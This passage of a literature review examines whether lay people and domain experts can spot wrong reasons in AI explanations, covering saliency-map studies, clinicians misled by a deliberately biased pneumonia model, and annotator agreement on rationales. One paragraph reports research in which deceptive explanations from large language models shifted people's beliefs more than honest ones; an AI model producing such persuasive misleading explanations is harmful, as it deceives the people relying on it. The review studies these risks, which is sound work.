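In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that the order in which users saw a tool's strengths and weaknesses affected how many mistakes they made. They gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects, and asked them to work out whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Half of the main rules involved things the tool recognised reliably, and half involved things it often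 got wrong. Students who met the reliable half first judged significantly more rules incorrectly, apparently because they had learned to rely on the tool. Students who met the unreliable half first made fewer mistakes but underrated what the tool did well. The order accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in errors.

Some of the students also saw explanations of the tool's results, but this did not remove the effect. The explanations also did not help students predict how the tool would classify a new video frame. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. However, those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

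Pesenti and colleagues looked for order effects in a task closer to explanatory interactive learning. In their first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, but the share of the model's boxes that were correct rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the rest. The clearest effect was on difficult images where the model's box was misplaced. Participants' final boxes overlapped the model's by 0.19 in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 0.24 in the other two. Early errors seem to have made people a little less willing to follow the model when unsure. They were probably unaware of this, because all three groups rated the model almost identically afterwards.

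The order of the errors also made a small difference to accuracy. People who saw most of the errors late scored 0.79 on correct boxes and 0.70 on misplaced ones, while people who saw a constant mix scored 0.80 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that the narrower gap in the first group may be due to practice or noise.

In the second experiment, three groups began with a session in which 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct. The software then paused for five seconds, supposedly to update the model with everyone's feedback, and all three groups did an identical second session. Average accuracy in that session was 0.78 in every group, and the groups agreed with the model to about the same extent. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. If so, a system that updates its model without telling users would lose this protection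 against the influence of earlier sessions.

The two studies' results probably differ because of what people could see. Nourani and colleagues let students choose which videos to open and gave them no way to correct the tool, so students had to decide how much to check, and a first impression could easily affect that decision. In the newer and larger study, the people moving boxes could see the evidence on every image. The clearest order effect among them appeared where the photograph was hard to read, which fits this explanation. For visible errors, this study is the better guide, and order effects look like a minor problem. The older result still matters where people have to search for errors.

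The box task also leaves out much of what makes wrong reasons hard to find. Participants knew from the instructions that the box should enclose the face, so they didn't have to work out what the model ought to use. A box has only one meaning, unlike the highlighted sports car. Participants could not resize the box, so they couldn't produce the loose outlines that real users draw. Because the classifier was fictitious, the experiments can't show whether the corrections would have improved a model.

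### Dog breeds and hidden shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One of the models had learned to use the background of the photograph.

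The maps came from three methods. The median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for the shortcut model with both plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image, the median was 3 for both models.

For every method, a majority of participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but ratings varied widely and some participants still recommended the model. They more firmly rejected a model with wrong labels in its training data, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and they mostly gave its predictions as their reason. People may therefore reject a model for wrong answers but accept one that gives right answers for wrong reasons, which is when corrections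 to explanations are most needed. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the choice of dog breeds may have encouraged participants to rely on the predictions, since people might do so less in a field they know nothing about.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used a similar rating task with 200 participants and warned half of them about possible shortcuts. Not all of the participants were lay users, but 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning. The table shows the median ratings.

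| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model 4, whether or not they had been warned. With a saliency map, the rating fell to 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests doubt more than rejection. The only rating below 3 in the table came from people who had been warned and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a model's output for a class responds to a named concept, such as a striped pattern.

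The warning also lowered the normal model's median rating by one point, both for people with concept scores and for people who saw only predictions. As in the box task, people who were readier to find fault also faulted things that were fine. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so one-point differences are weak evidence, but nothing in them suggests that a warning improved people's judgment when they had no useful explanation.

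Part of the failure lies in the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the shortcut was a text tag on dog photographs, the maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. When it was a blurred background, they scored between 0.29 and 0.35, so even an attentive person had little to notice. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the displayed image, and concept scores exist only for concepts someone has thought to test, so these explanations are of little use to a person who doesn't already suspect a shortcut.

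Lay users may misjudge a network's reasons even when they know which features to check. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. In one of them, researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each one depended on the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at four pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had each been to the network. The workers knew exactly which two features to consider but did barely better than chance.

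Workers shown saliency maps identified the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment used two types of saliency map, and whenever one type led workers to the right answer, the other did not. Someone correcting such a network might therefore have marked the caption or left it alone, depending on which type the software used.

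### Why the wider literature looks more hopeful

Müller nevertheless concludes that saliency maps are a valuable tool for finding biases in a model. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps against giving no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% at least one null result. These add up to more than 100% because a study with several conditions can count more than once. Benefits were most consistent in tasks that involved finding bugs or biases, and Müller counts both of the dog-breed experiments as support.

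The same ratings can support both conclusions because the researchers apply different tests. Müller counts it as a benefit if people with a saliency map are less inclined to recommend a faulty model, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether people reject the model. Explanatory interactive learning requires users to mark a particular feature, because the software can train only on such marks. A person who rates a model 3 out of 5 and feels uneasy about it has not yet given a correction. Neither dog-breed experiment asked participants to mark the shortcut, so even the favourable reading doesn't show whether they could have.

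Two other patterns in the review suggest that users may struggle to make these corrections. Saliency maps tend to help people judge a model when its prediction is wrong, but to be useless or even harmful when it is right. People also tend to assume that whatever a model used for a correct prediction must be relevant, so they would tend to accept a grey square highlighted beside a correct "7". However, interviews with professional AI developers suggest that maps can help them see that a model has bugs even when its answers are right. The interviews also suggest that developers who have found one apparent problem may stop looking for others, which matters for data like the skin photographs, where the first shortcut hid a second.

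*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested how much the best possible map could help. Participants with machine learning experience compared two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had actually learned to detect cars, vans and trucks because of wrong labels in its training data. For each new image, participants had to say which network was more likely to be right.

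Participants were right 67.8% of the time without explanations and 75.6% with an idealised map, which the researchers designed so that its pattern revealed the answer. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps only during training were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 48.9% for those who also saw them during the test. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect modest ones. The idealised map helped people describe the fault: 41.7% of those who saw it mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. Being able to describe a fault did not reliably help participants judge individual images, and people make corrections image by image.

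### Believing a wrong explanation

People sometimes adopt a wrong reason as well as overlook it. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Some received correct advice with an incorrect written explanation, the combination that explanatory interactive learning relies on people to catch. These participants picked up flawed reasoning from the explanation, and incorrect explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone.

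Nobody had asked these participants to correct the explanations, and few lay people know enough about architecture to do so. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* adds that such experiments measured how accurately people and AI worked together, so a drop in accuracy could come from a change in trust as well as from misunderstanding. It also describes a bird-identification experiment in which misleading explanations harmed non-experts most. In interactive learning, a person who has seen the same wrong reason many times may come to believe it and then confirm it as correct.

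People are also poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran one study with 40 people and another with 107 crowd workers, and found that non-technical users felt they understood a model less well after they were tested on it. A system that only asks users whether an explanation makes sense will therefore get approval from some users who have misunderstood it.

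Written explanations carry a further risk because they can argue for a conclusion. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that when an AI system explains a wrong answer, a poor explanation may reveal the error, while a credible one may persuade people to accept it. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse at the task. In work on news and misinformation, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, 2025).

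But people don't accept every plausible explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked participants whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Participants tended to stick to their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw the bogus explanations followed the AI. Prior opinions may explain why this result differs from that of the architecture study, since almost anyone can form a view about a pop song but far fewer people can tell architectural styles apart.

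In the 2025 experiment with interactive graphs, people usually found the exact faulty step in a language model's reasoning. Each step states a claim that a reader can check, unlike a highlighted patch of pixels. The dog-breed results therefore no longer support a general claim that people can't find faults in explanations. They remain good evidence about saliency maps and similar displays, which people are still asked to correct in most explanatory interactive learning on images.

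For those displays, a designer may be able to turn part of the harder task into the easier one by stating the right reason at the start. The people moving boxes didn't need to know what a misplaced box had landed on, only that boxes belong on faces. Likewise, the instruction "only the strokes matter" would rule out a grey square, a caption or a watermark, as well as shortcuts the designer has never thought of. A general warning about shortcuts doesn't tell people where the highlight should be. This is a conjecture, because neither Pesenti and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of instruction. Stating the right reason would not help with a shortcut that overlaps the object, or when lay people can't tell where the highlight belongs. They can tell with faces and digits, but a knee x-ray would need a specialist.

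## Whether domain experts do better

Domain experts can often say where a highlight belongs when lay people can't, because they know which features bear on an outcome and which merely accompany it. With such knowledge, a doctor could reject the rule about asthma, and the plant physiologist ruled out the agar. Adebayo and colleagues hold that deciding that a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

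Medical training teaches people to find disease in an x-ray, but not how networks fail, so it doesn't prepare them to ask whether a network has worked out the patient's age from the bones. There are also shortcuts that even experts can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images that showed no sign of it to human experts. Expertise may also make a bad explanation more convincing, because someone who knows what could be wrong with a patch of lung can think of a good reason for the model to highlight it.

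Most research on experts measures the decisions they make when shown an explanation, which is only indirect evidence of how reliable their corrections are. A radiologist can ignore a bad heat map and reach the right diagnosis from the x-ray alone, without noticing what was wrong with the model. Another may see that the heat map is wrong and still accept the model's prediction.

### Clinicians and a biased model

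In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states a problem similar to the grey-square problem. The clinicians reviewed information about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest x-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

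Each clinician saw two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of those six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone.

The explanations were heat maps laid over the x-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

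The table shows the changes in accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues reported, in percentage points, and the accuracy each change implies.

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
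| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps did not reliably help clinicians resist the biased model. They recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit large enough to recover more than half of the loss. Still, it shows that heat maps are a poor safeguard, because clinicians who had them did far worse than clinicians with no AI.

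A clinician who recognised the fault and ignored the prediction should have scored about 73%. The average was 63.9%, which suggests that many either missed the fault or didn't understand what it implied. They almost certainly had the medical knowledge, since clinicians who treat pneumonia know that it doesn't occur in the collarbone. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Some participants might have correctly marked the bones as irrelevant if the software had asked, but the trial measured their diagnoses instead.

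*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests another remedy on the same medical problem. The software withholds predictions that are likely to do harm and tells the clinician when it does so. This reduced the harm overall, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated. The researchers also assumed a mechanism that could already identify which predictions to withhold, which would make an expert's corrections much less necessary.

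### Do other specialists gain from explanations?

Specialists in other fields have gained little from seeing explanations in addition to predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The improvement from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

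Two studies of melanoma diagnosis used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations significantly raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations than without.

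Explanations may at least raise doubts about a wrong prediction. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. The standard errors were large, so this is only weak evidence.

Written reasoning looks more promising. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step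 reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 80.0% of the time if it came first in a list of five, 30.4% if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and almost the same, 30.6%, if it came in the plain format. The model was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than in the plain format (75%), which may explain part of the radiologists' advantage.

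Another comparison in the study is closer to the task of explanatory interactive learning. When the model reached the right diagnosis through faulty step-by-step reasoning, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 94.0% of cases, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. This is a good outcome for the patient, and some radiologists may have noticed the faulty reasoning and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Their diagnoses would not show that, so a system that learned only from those diagnoses would never receive the correction.

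### When a good explanation misleads an expert

Experts can also abandon a correct answer because a wrong prediction comes with a convincing explanation. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. A short identification test sorted them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

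Each participant named 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The explanation was either a written description or the three most similar pictures from the training data. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of the explanations in each group were incorrect, meaning they did not fit the species the AI named. For example, a description might mention a grey head that the species doesn't have, or the pictures might show other species.

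Experts did better than non-experts throughout. With the AI's help, they identified about 56% of the birds, compared with the AI's 50%, and they outperformed it even when the explanations were incorrect. Non-experts never beat the AI. With pictures, they were right 49% of the time when the explanation was correct and 37% when it was not. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* suggests that people can fall back on intuition in image tasks when the explanation is poor, which likely explains the experts' resilience, since experienced birders have more intuition to draw on.

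The exception was when an expert had the right answer and the AI then suggested a wrong one. Experts kept their own answer 57% of the time when the three pictures did not fit the AI's suggestion, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species the AI had named. The matching pictures apparently made the wrong suggestion more convincing. Written descriptions had no significant effect of this kind.

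In about 60% of the cases where both the suggestion and the pictures were incorrect, the pictures were consistent with the bird in the photograph. This may be a simpler cause of part of that gap, since the pictures could have confirmed the expert's first answer without exposing any fault in the AI. Still, 29% is low for people who had already identified the bird correctly, which suggests that a coherent explanation can outweigh an expert's own knowledge.

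The advantage of expertise also depends on how much more experts know than novices. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI's feedback was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The qualified group included people with little clinical experience, whose skills may have been close to those of final-year students.

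### Experts notice errors and remember them

The clearest sign that domain knowledge helps people notice a model's faults comes from *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020). In that study, novices and people who had studied entomology for at least a year viewed 40 photographs of insects and spiders. Each photograph came with a species label, supposedly from an AI, and a saliency map. Only 47.5% of the labels were right. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

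Novices trusted the system whether they saw its correct labels or its errors first, and they overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they couldn't spot the errors. Among people with entomological training, trust began high and fell as errors appeared if the correct labels came first, but began low and hardly recovered if the errors came first. Of the 27 trained people who saw the errors first, 11 expressed strong distrust at the end and only 8 reported that their trust had risen.

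This differs from the box-moving experiments, in which early errors had little effect on lay people's corrections. A model in interactive learning usually performs worst in the first rounds, so experts see its errors early. An entomologist who has lost trust in the system may reject sound explanations or stop using the system. Withholding explanations until the model has improved, as Teso and Kersting suggested, would not fully prevent this, because the trained participants were reacting to wrong labels.

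However, the study doesn't show that entomologists detect wrong reasons in explanations. An entomologist on the research team made every saliency map by marking the regions she would use to identify the animal, so the maps showed an expert's reasons even when the label was wrong.

### Knowing the field and knowing the machine

Most of Nourani and colleagues' novices were studying computing, yet they still trusted a system that was wrong more than half the time. In another experiment, Im and colleagues recruited people with machine-learning experience, but even an idealised map did not significantly help them judge individual images.

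A clinician correcting an explanation that highlights bones needs medical knowledge to rule them out as evidence of pneumonia and some knowledge of models to conclude that the network has learned to estimate age.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, isolated the effect of domain knowledge by giving 96 people explanations for a network's classifications of either familiar numerals or numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity substantially changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the explanations.

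Spitzer and colleagues compared 56 radiologists who rated their IT skills as very good with 43 who did not, and found that step-by-step reasoning tended to help both groups. They found a similar pattern among general and specialised radiologists. But general computer skill is a weak measure of whether someone knows how models fail. None of these studies varied domain knowledge and knowledge of model failures independently, so they can't show whether a doctor who learned about shortcuts would correct a model better than one who didn't.

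### When experts judge and change the reasons

A few studies have asked specialists about the explanations themselves. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps from a model that diagnoses a group of muscle diseases. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic", fell in the wrong place and missed relevant areas. Five of the seven fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The radiologists could tell that the maps were poor, but maps this diffuse are easier to fault than one that neatly highlights the wrong area.

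In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three pathologists rated 150 heat maps for whether they highlighted diagnostically relevant parts of a cell. Only one pathologist saw each image, so the ratings can't show whether a second would have faulted the same maps.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, provide the most direct evidence, because they let experts change a model's reasons. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs of skin with the help of a concept bottleneck model. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", to decide whether the lesion was malignant, and the clinicians could change any concept with a slider.

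Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes. Furby and colleagues classed 48 as error corrections and the rest as adjustments, often made to see how the model would respond. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve, and only 14 of the changes altered a diagnosis at all. The model seems to have given little weight to the features the clinicians thought worth changing.

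Simulated experts have done better. *NeRD* (2026) describes a model that diagnoses skin lesions by writing out its reasoning as statements about concepts. In 73 cases that the model had misdiagnosed, the researchers replaced its wrong statements with the correct ones from the dataset. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. The researchers describe this as a realistic picture of clinicians reviewing risky cases, but clinicians would not already know which diagnoses were wrong, and their corrections would not all be perfect.

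Furby and colleagues also ran a study in which lay people used a similar model to play blackjack. Its concepts were facts anyone can check, such as the total value of a player's cards. Lay people's changes maintained or improved the model's choice of move when it often misread the cards, but tended to make that choice worse when it was already reading them almost perfectly. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison between experts and lay people, but the results suggest that success depends on whether the user can check the concept and whether the model uses it sensibly, as well as on expertise.

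Experts judge cases better than lay people and are better at noticing that a model's answer is wrong, but these studies don't establish that experts find more of the faults in its reasons. The studies in which radiologists and dermatology clinicians faulted a model's reasons had no lay comparison group, and a model whose heat maps highlighted bones badly misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. To settle the question, researchers would have to give experts and lay people the same explanations, with known faults, and count the faults each group marks.

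## How often people disagree about the right reasons

To count the faults people find in a model's explanations, researchers need to know which reasons are wrong. When they add a grey square to an image, they know exactly which pixels are the wrong reason. For a hateful post or a tissue sample, they have to rely on people's judgments of which evidence is right, and those judgments often differ.

Researchers usually study this disagreement by asking several people to mark the words or regions that support a label, which together form a rationale. People normally mark rationales without seeing a model's explanation, so agreement on rationales is only indirect evidence about agreement on corrections to a model's explanation.

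### One disagreement, several scores

Two people who labelled posts by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this kind of luck:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. If both call half of the posts hateful and they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles missing answers.

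For marked words or regions, researchers often measure overlap instead. If *A* and *B* are the sets of pixels or words that two people marked,

$$
\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}
$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area both people marked divided by the area that either marked. Dice divides the shared area by the average size of the two marks. When people mark words instead of areas, Dice is the same as the F1 score between their marks.

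Suppose Priya and Tom both label the same 784-pixel image of a digit "7". Priya marks the top stroke, which distinguishes a 7 from a 1. Tom marks the corner where that stroke turns down into the stem, which distinguishes it from a 9 with its rounded top. Each marks 60 pixels, and 30 of these are the same. Together they mark 60 + 60 − 30 = 90 pixels, so they agree on a third of the pixels that either of them marked. Neither marks the other 694.

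| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the label | both chose "7" | 100% |
| Pixels treated alike | (30 + 694) / 784 | 92% |
| Dice | 60 / 120 | 0.50 |
| Kappa over pixels | (0.9235 − 0.8587) / (1 − 0.8587) | 0.46 |
| IoU | 30 / 90 | 0.33 |

All five results describe the same two people. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses an even stricter rule to compare models with people: two rationales match only if their IoU is above 0.5. By that rule, Priya and Tom don't match at all.

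### Agreement on words

*ERASER* is a benchmark that brings together seven text datasets with human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement for six of them.

| Dataset | Task | Kappa for rationales | Documents checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims against sources | 0.85 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.73 | 99 |
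| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative review | 0.71 | 96 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 0.62 | 100 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.62 | 199 |

These high figures overstate how well two people agree. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. For others, members of their team marked some documents and compared their marks with the existing rationales.

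Each film review had two annotators. On average, annotators had marked 99% of the words in the majority version, but only 69% of the words they marked were in it. If a majority of two means both, the majority version contains only words that both people marked, which would explain the 99%. The 69% is then the better guide to how much of one person's rationale the other shared.

The tasks also give annotators different amounts of freedom. In FEVER, annotators choose whole sentences, which gives them fewer ways to differ than choosing words. In e-SNLI, rules determine which of the two sentences annotators may or must highlight.

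Classifying hate speech is more subjective. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab and had three crowd workers label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. Although the workers had passed a pilot test that admitted only 253 of 621 people, alpha for the labels was just 0.46, and on 919 posts the three workers chose three different labels. For posts that most of them labeled hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, an average of about 5.5 per post.

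In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on labels and on reasons in the same data. They used HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per post | Three crowd workers | Two experts |
| Possible labels | Three | Two |
| Alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
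| Alpha for rationales | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| IoU of marked words | 0.35 | 0.67 |

On HateXplain, two people's marks overlap by about a third on average, as Priya's and Tom's do. The experts agreed much more, though they had an easier choice of labels.

The Brazilian experts agreed more about labels than about reasons. The HateXplain workers agreed more about reasons, probably because Mathew and colleagues collected rationales only from posts that most workers had already found objectionable. People can also agree on which words are objectionable but disagree about how to label the post. In one example from Muscato and colleagues, a post attacks supporters of immigration, and all three annotators marked four words in common. Two of them called the post hate speech, and their marks had an IoU of 0.83. The third called it merely offensive and was the only one to mark the insult "idiot".

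Some HateXplain workers had to highlight words to justify a label they hadn't chosen, because Mathew and colleagues couldn't always get the original annotator to do it. These workers may have marked different words from the ones that led the original annotator to the label.

### Agreement among medical specialists

For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 pathologists with a median of 15 years' experience. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by Gleason patterns, which describe how far the tissue has lost its normal gland structure. For each of 1,015 tissue images, three of the pathologists independently outlined features and chose an explanation for each feature from a fixed list, such as "poorly formed glands". Every explanation belongs to one Gleason pattern, and most divide into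 more detailed sub-explanations, so agreement can be measured on the pattern, the explanation and the sub-explanation.

| Share of tissue pixels | All three agreed | Two agreed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 61.3% | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Explanation | 45.4% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Sub-explanation | 30.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% |

The pathologists agreed less when they had to give more specific reasons. Part of this drop is automatic, because a longer list of possible reasons gives people more ways to differ. The pathologists also had a Gleason score for each image as guidance, which probably raised their agreement on the pattern. But agreement on some features was low even after correcting for chance. Fleiss' kappa for whether a feature appeared anywhere in an image was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed ones, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single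 cells.

Pathologists who agreed that a feature was present often outlined it differently. For the four least common features, between 88% and 95% of the marked pixels came from one pathologist alone, so a single specialist's outline of such a feature is a weak basis for a feedback mask. One of the four is comedonecrosis, a form of tissue death that pathologists have to look for when they assess a patient's risk.

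Skin specialists also differ widely in the reasons they give. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians first worked without AI and chose from a list the features that justified their diagnosis. Two clinicians looking at the same image had an average Dice score of 0.28 for the features they chose. Some of these pairs may have reached different diagnoses, so the score may partly reflect disagreement about labels. The AI system's overlap with clinicians was 0.27, about the same as the clinicians' overlap with each other. The researchers describe the system as strongly aligned with clinicians, but the clinicians themselves agreed little.

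The overlap between the AI and a clinician was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. Signs of disease may be easier to agree on than signs of its absence. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) describes a similar problem in text. People can highlight a personal attack in a comment, but they have nothing to highlight when there isn't one.

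### What the instructions ask for

Some disagreement comes from what people are asked to mark. Tan compares two sets of instructions for collecting rationales from reviews. One asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while the other asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. Two people could each follow a different set perfectly and mark quite different words.

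Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how instructions affect annotations. They gave crowd workers 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, together with the right answers, and asked which words were important. Three workers marked each text under each of seven sets of instructions. Four sets were vague, for example asking for words that "support" the answer. Two added examples of finished annotations. The most precise set told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer.

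On the film reviews, workers agreed most under the precise instruction. They marked 21% of the words, compared with 29% to 38% under the vague instructions. Workers who saw long phrases marked in the examples marked more words themselves, but the examples did not increase agreement. Workers can apply the removal test to any word, but they have to guess the rule behind an example.

These results mostly didn't hold for the common-sense questions, where agreement was already fairly high. Chiang and Lee suggest that people share common sense more than opinions about films, and that the questions were so short that everyone focused on the same words.

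The removal test suits evidence that the answer depends on, but it may miss good evidence when the text contains more than one piece of it. One review in the study calls a film "one of the best films of the year" and also "a psychological masterpiece". Deleting either phrase alone would hardly change anyone's confidence that the review is positive, so workers who applied the test strictly could agree perfectly while marking neither.

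Careless work explains another part of the disagreement. Before Chiang and Lee screened their workers, those with approval rates above 80% marked no words in about 17% of their annotations of common-sense questions, although the instructions said such work would be rejected. The figure was 1.7% among those with approval rates above 95%. Even some of the highly rated workers marked only the first word or chose words apparently at random.

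Training can raise agreement further. *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes a hate-speech dataset in three languages, where agreement on rationales was 61% to 80% at first. Agreement rose after the researchers held extra guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the data again. The rise may mean that the annotators made fewer mistakes, or that they had learned which words the researchers wanted.

### Age and ethnicity

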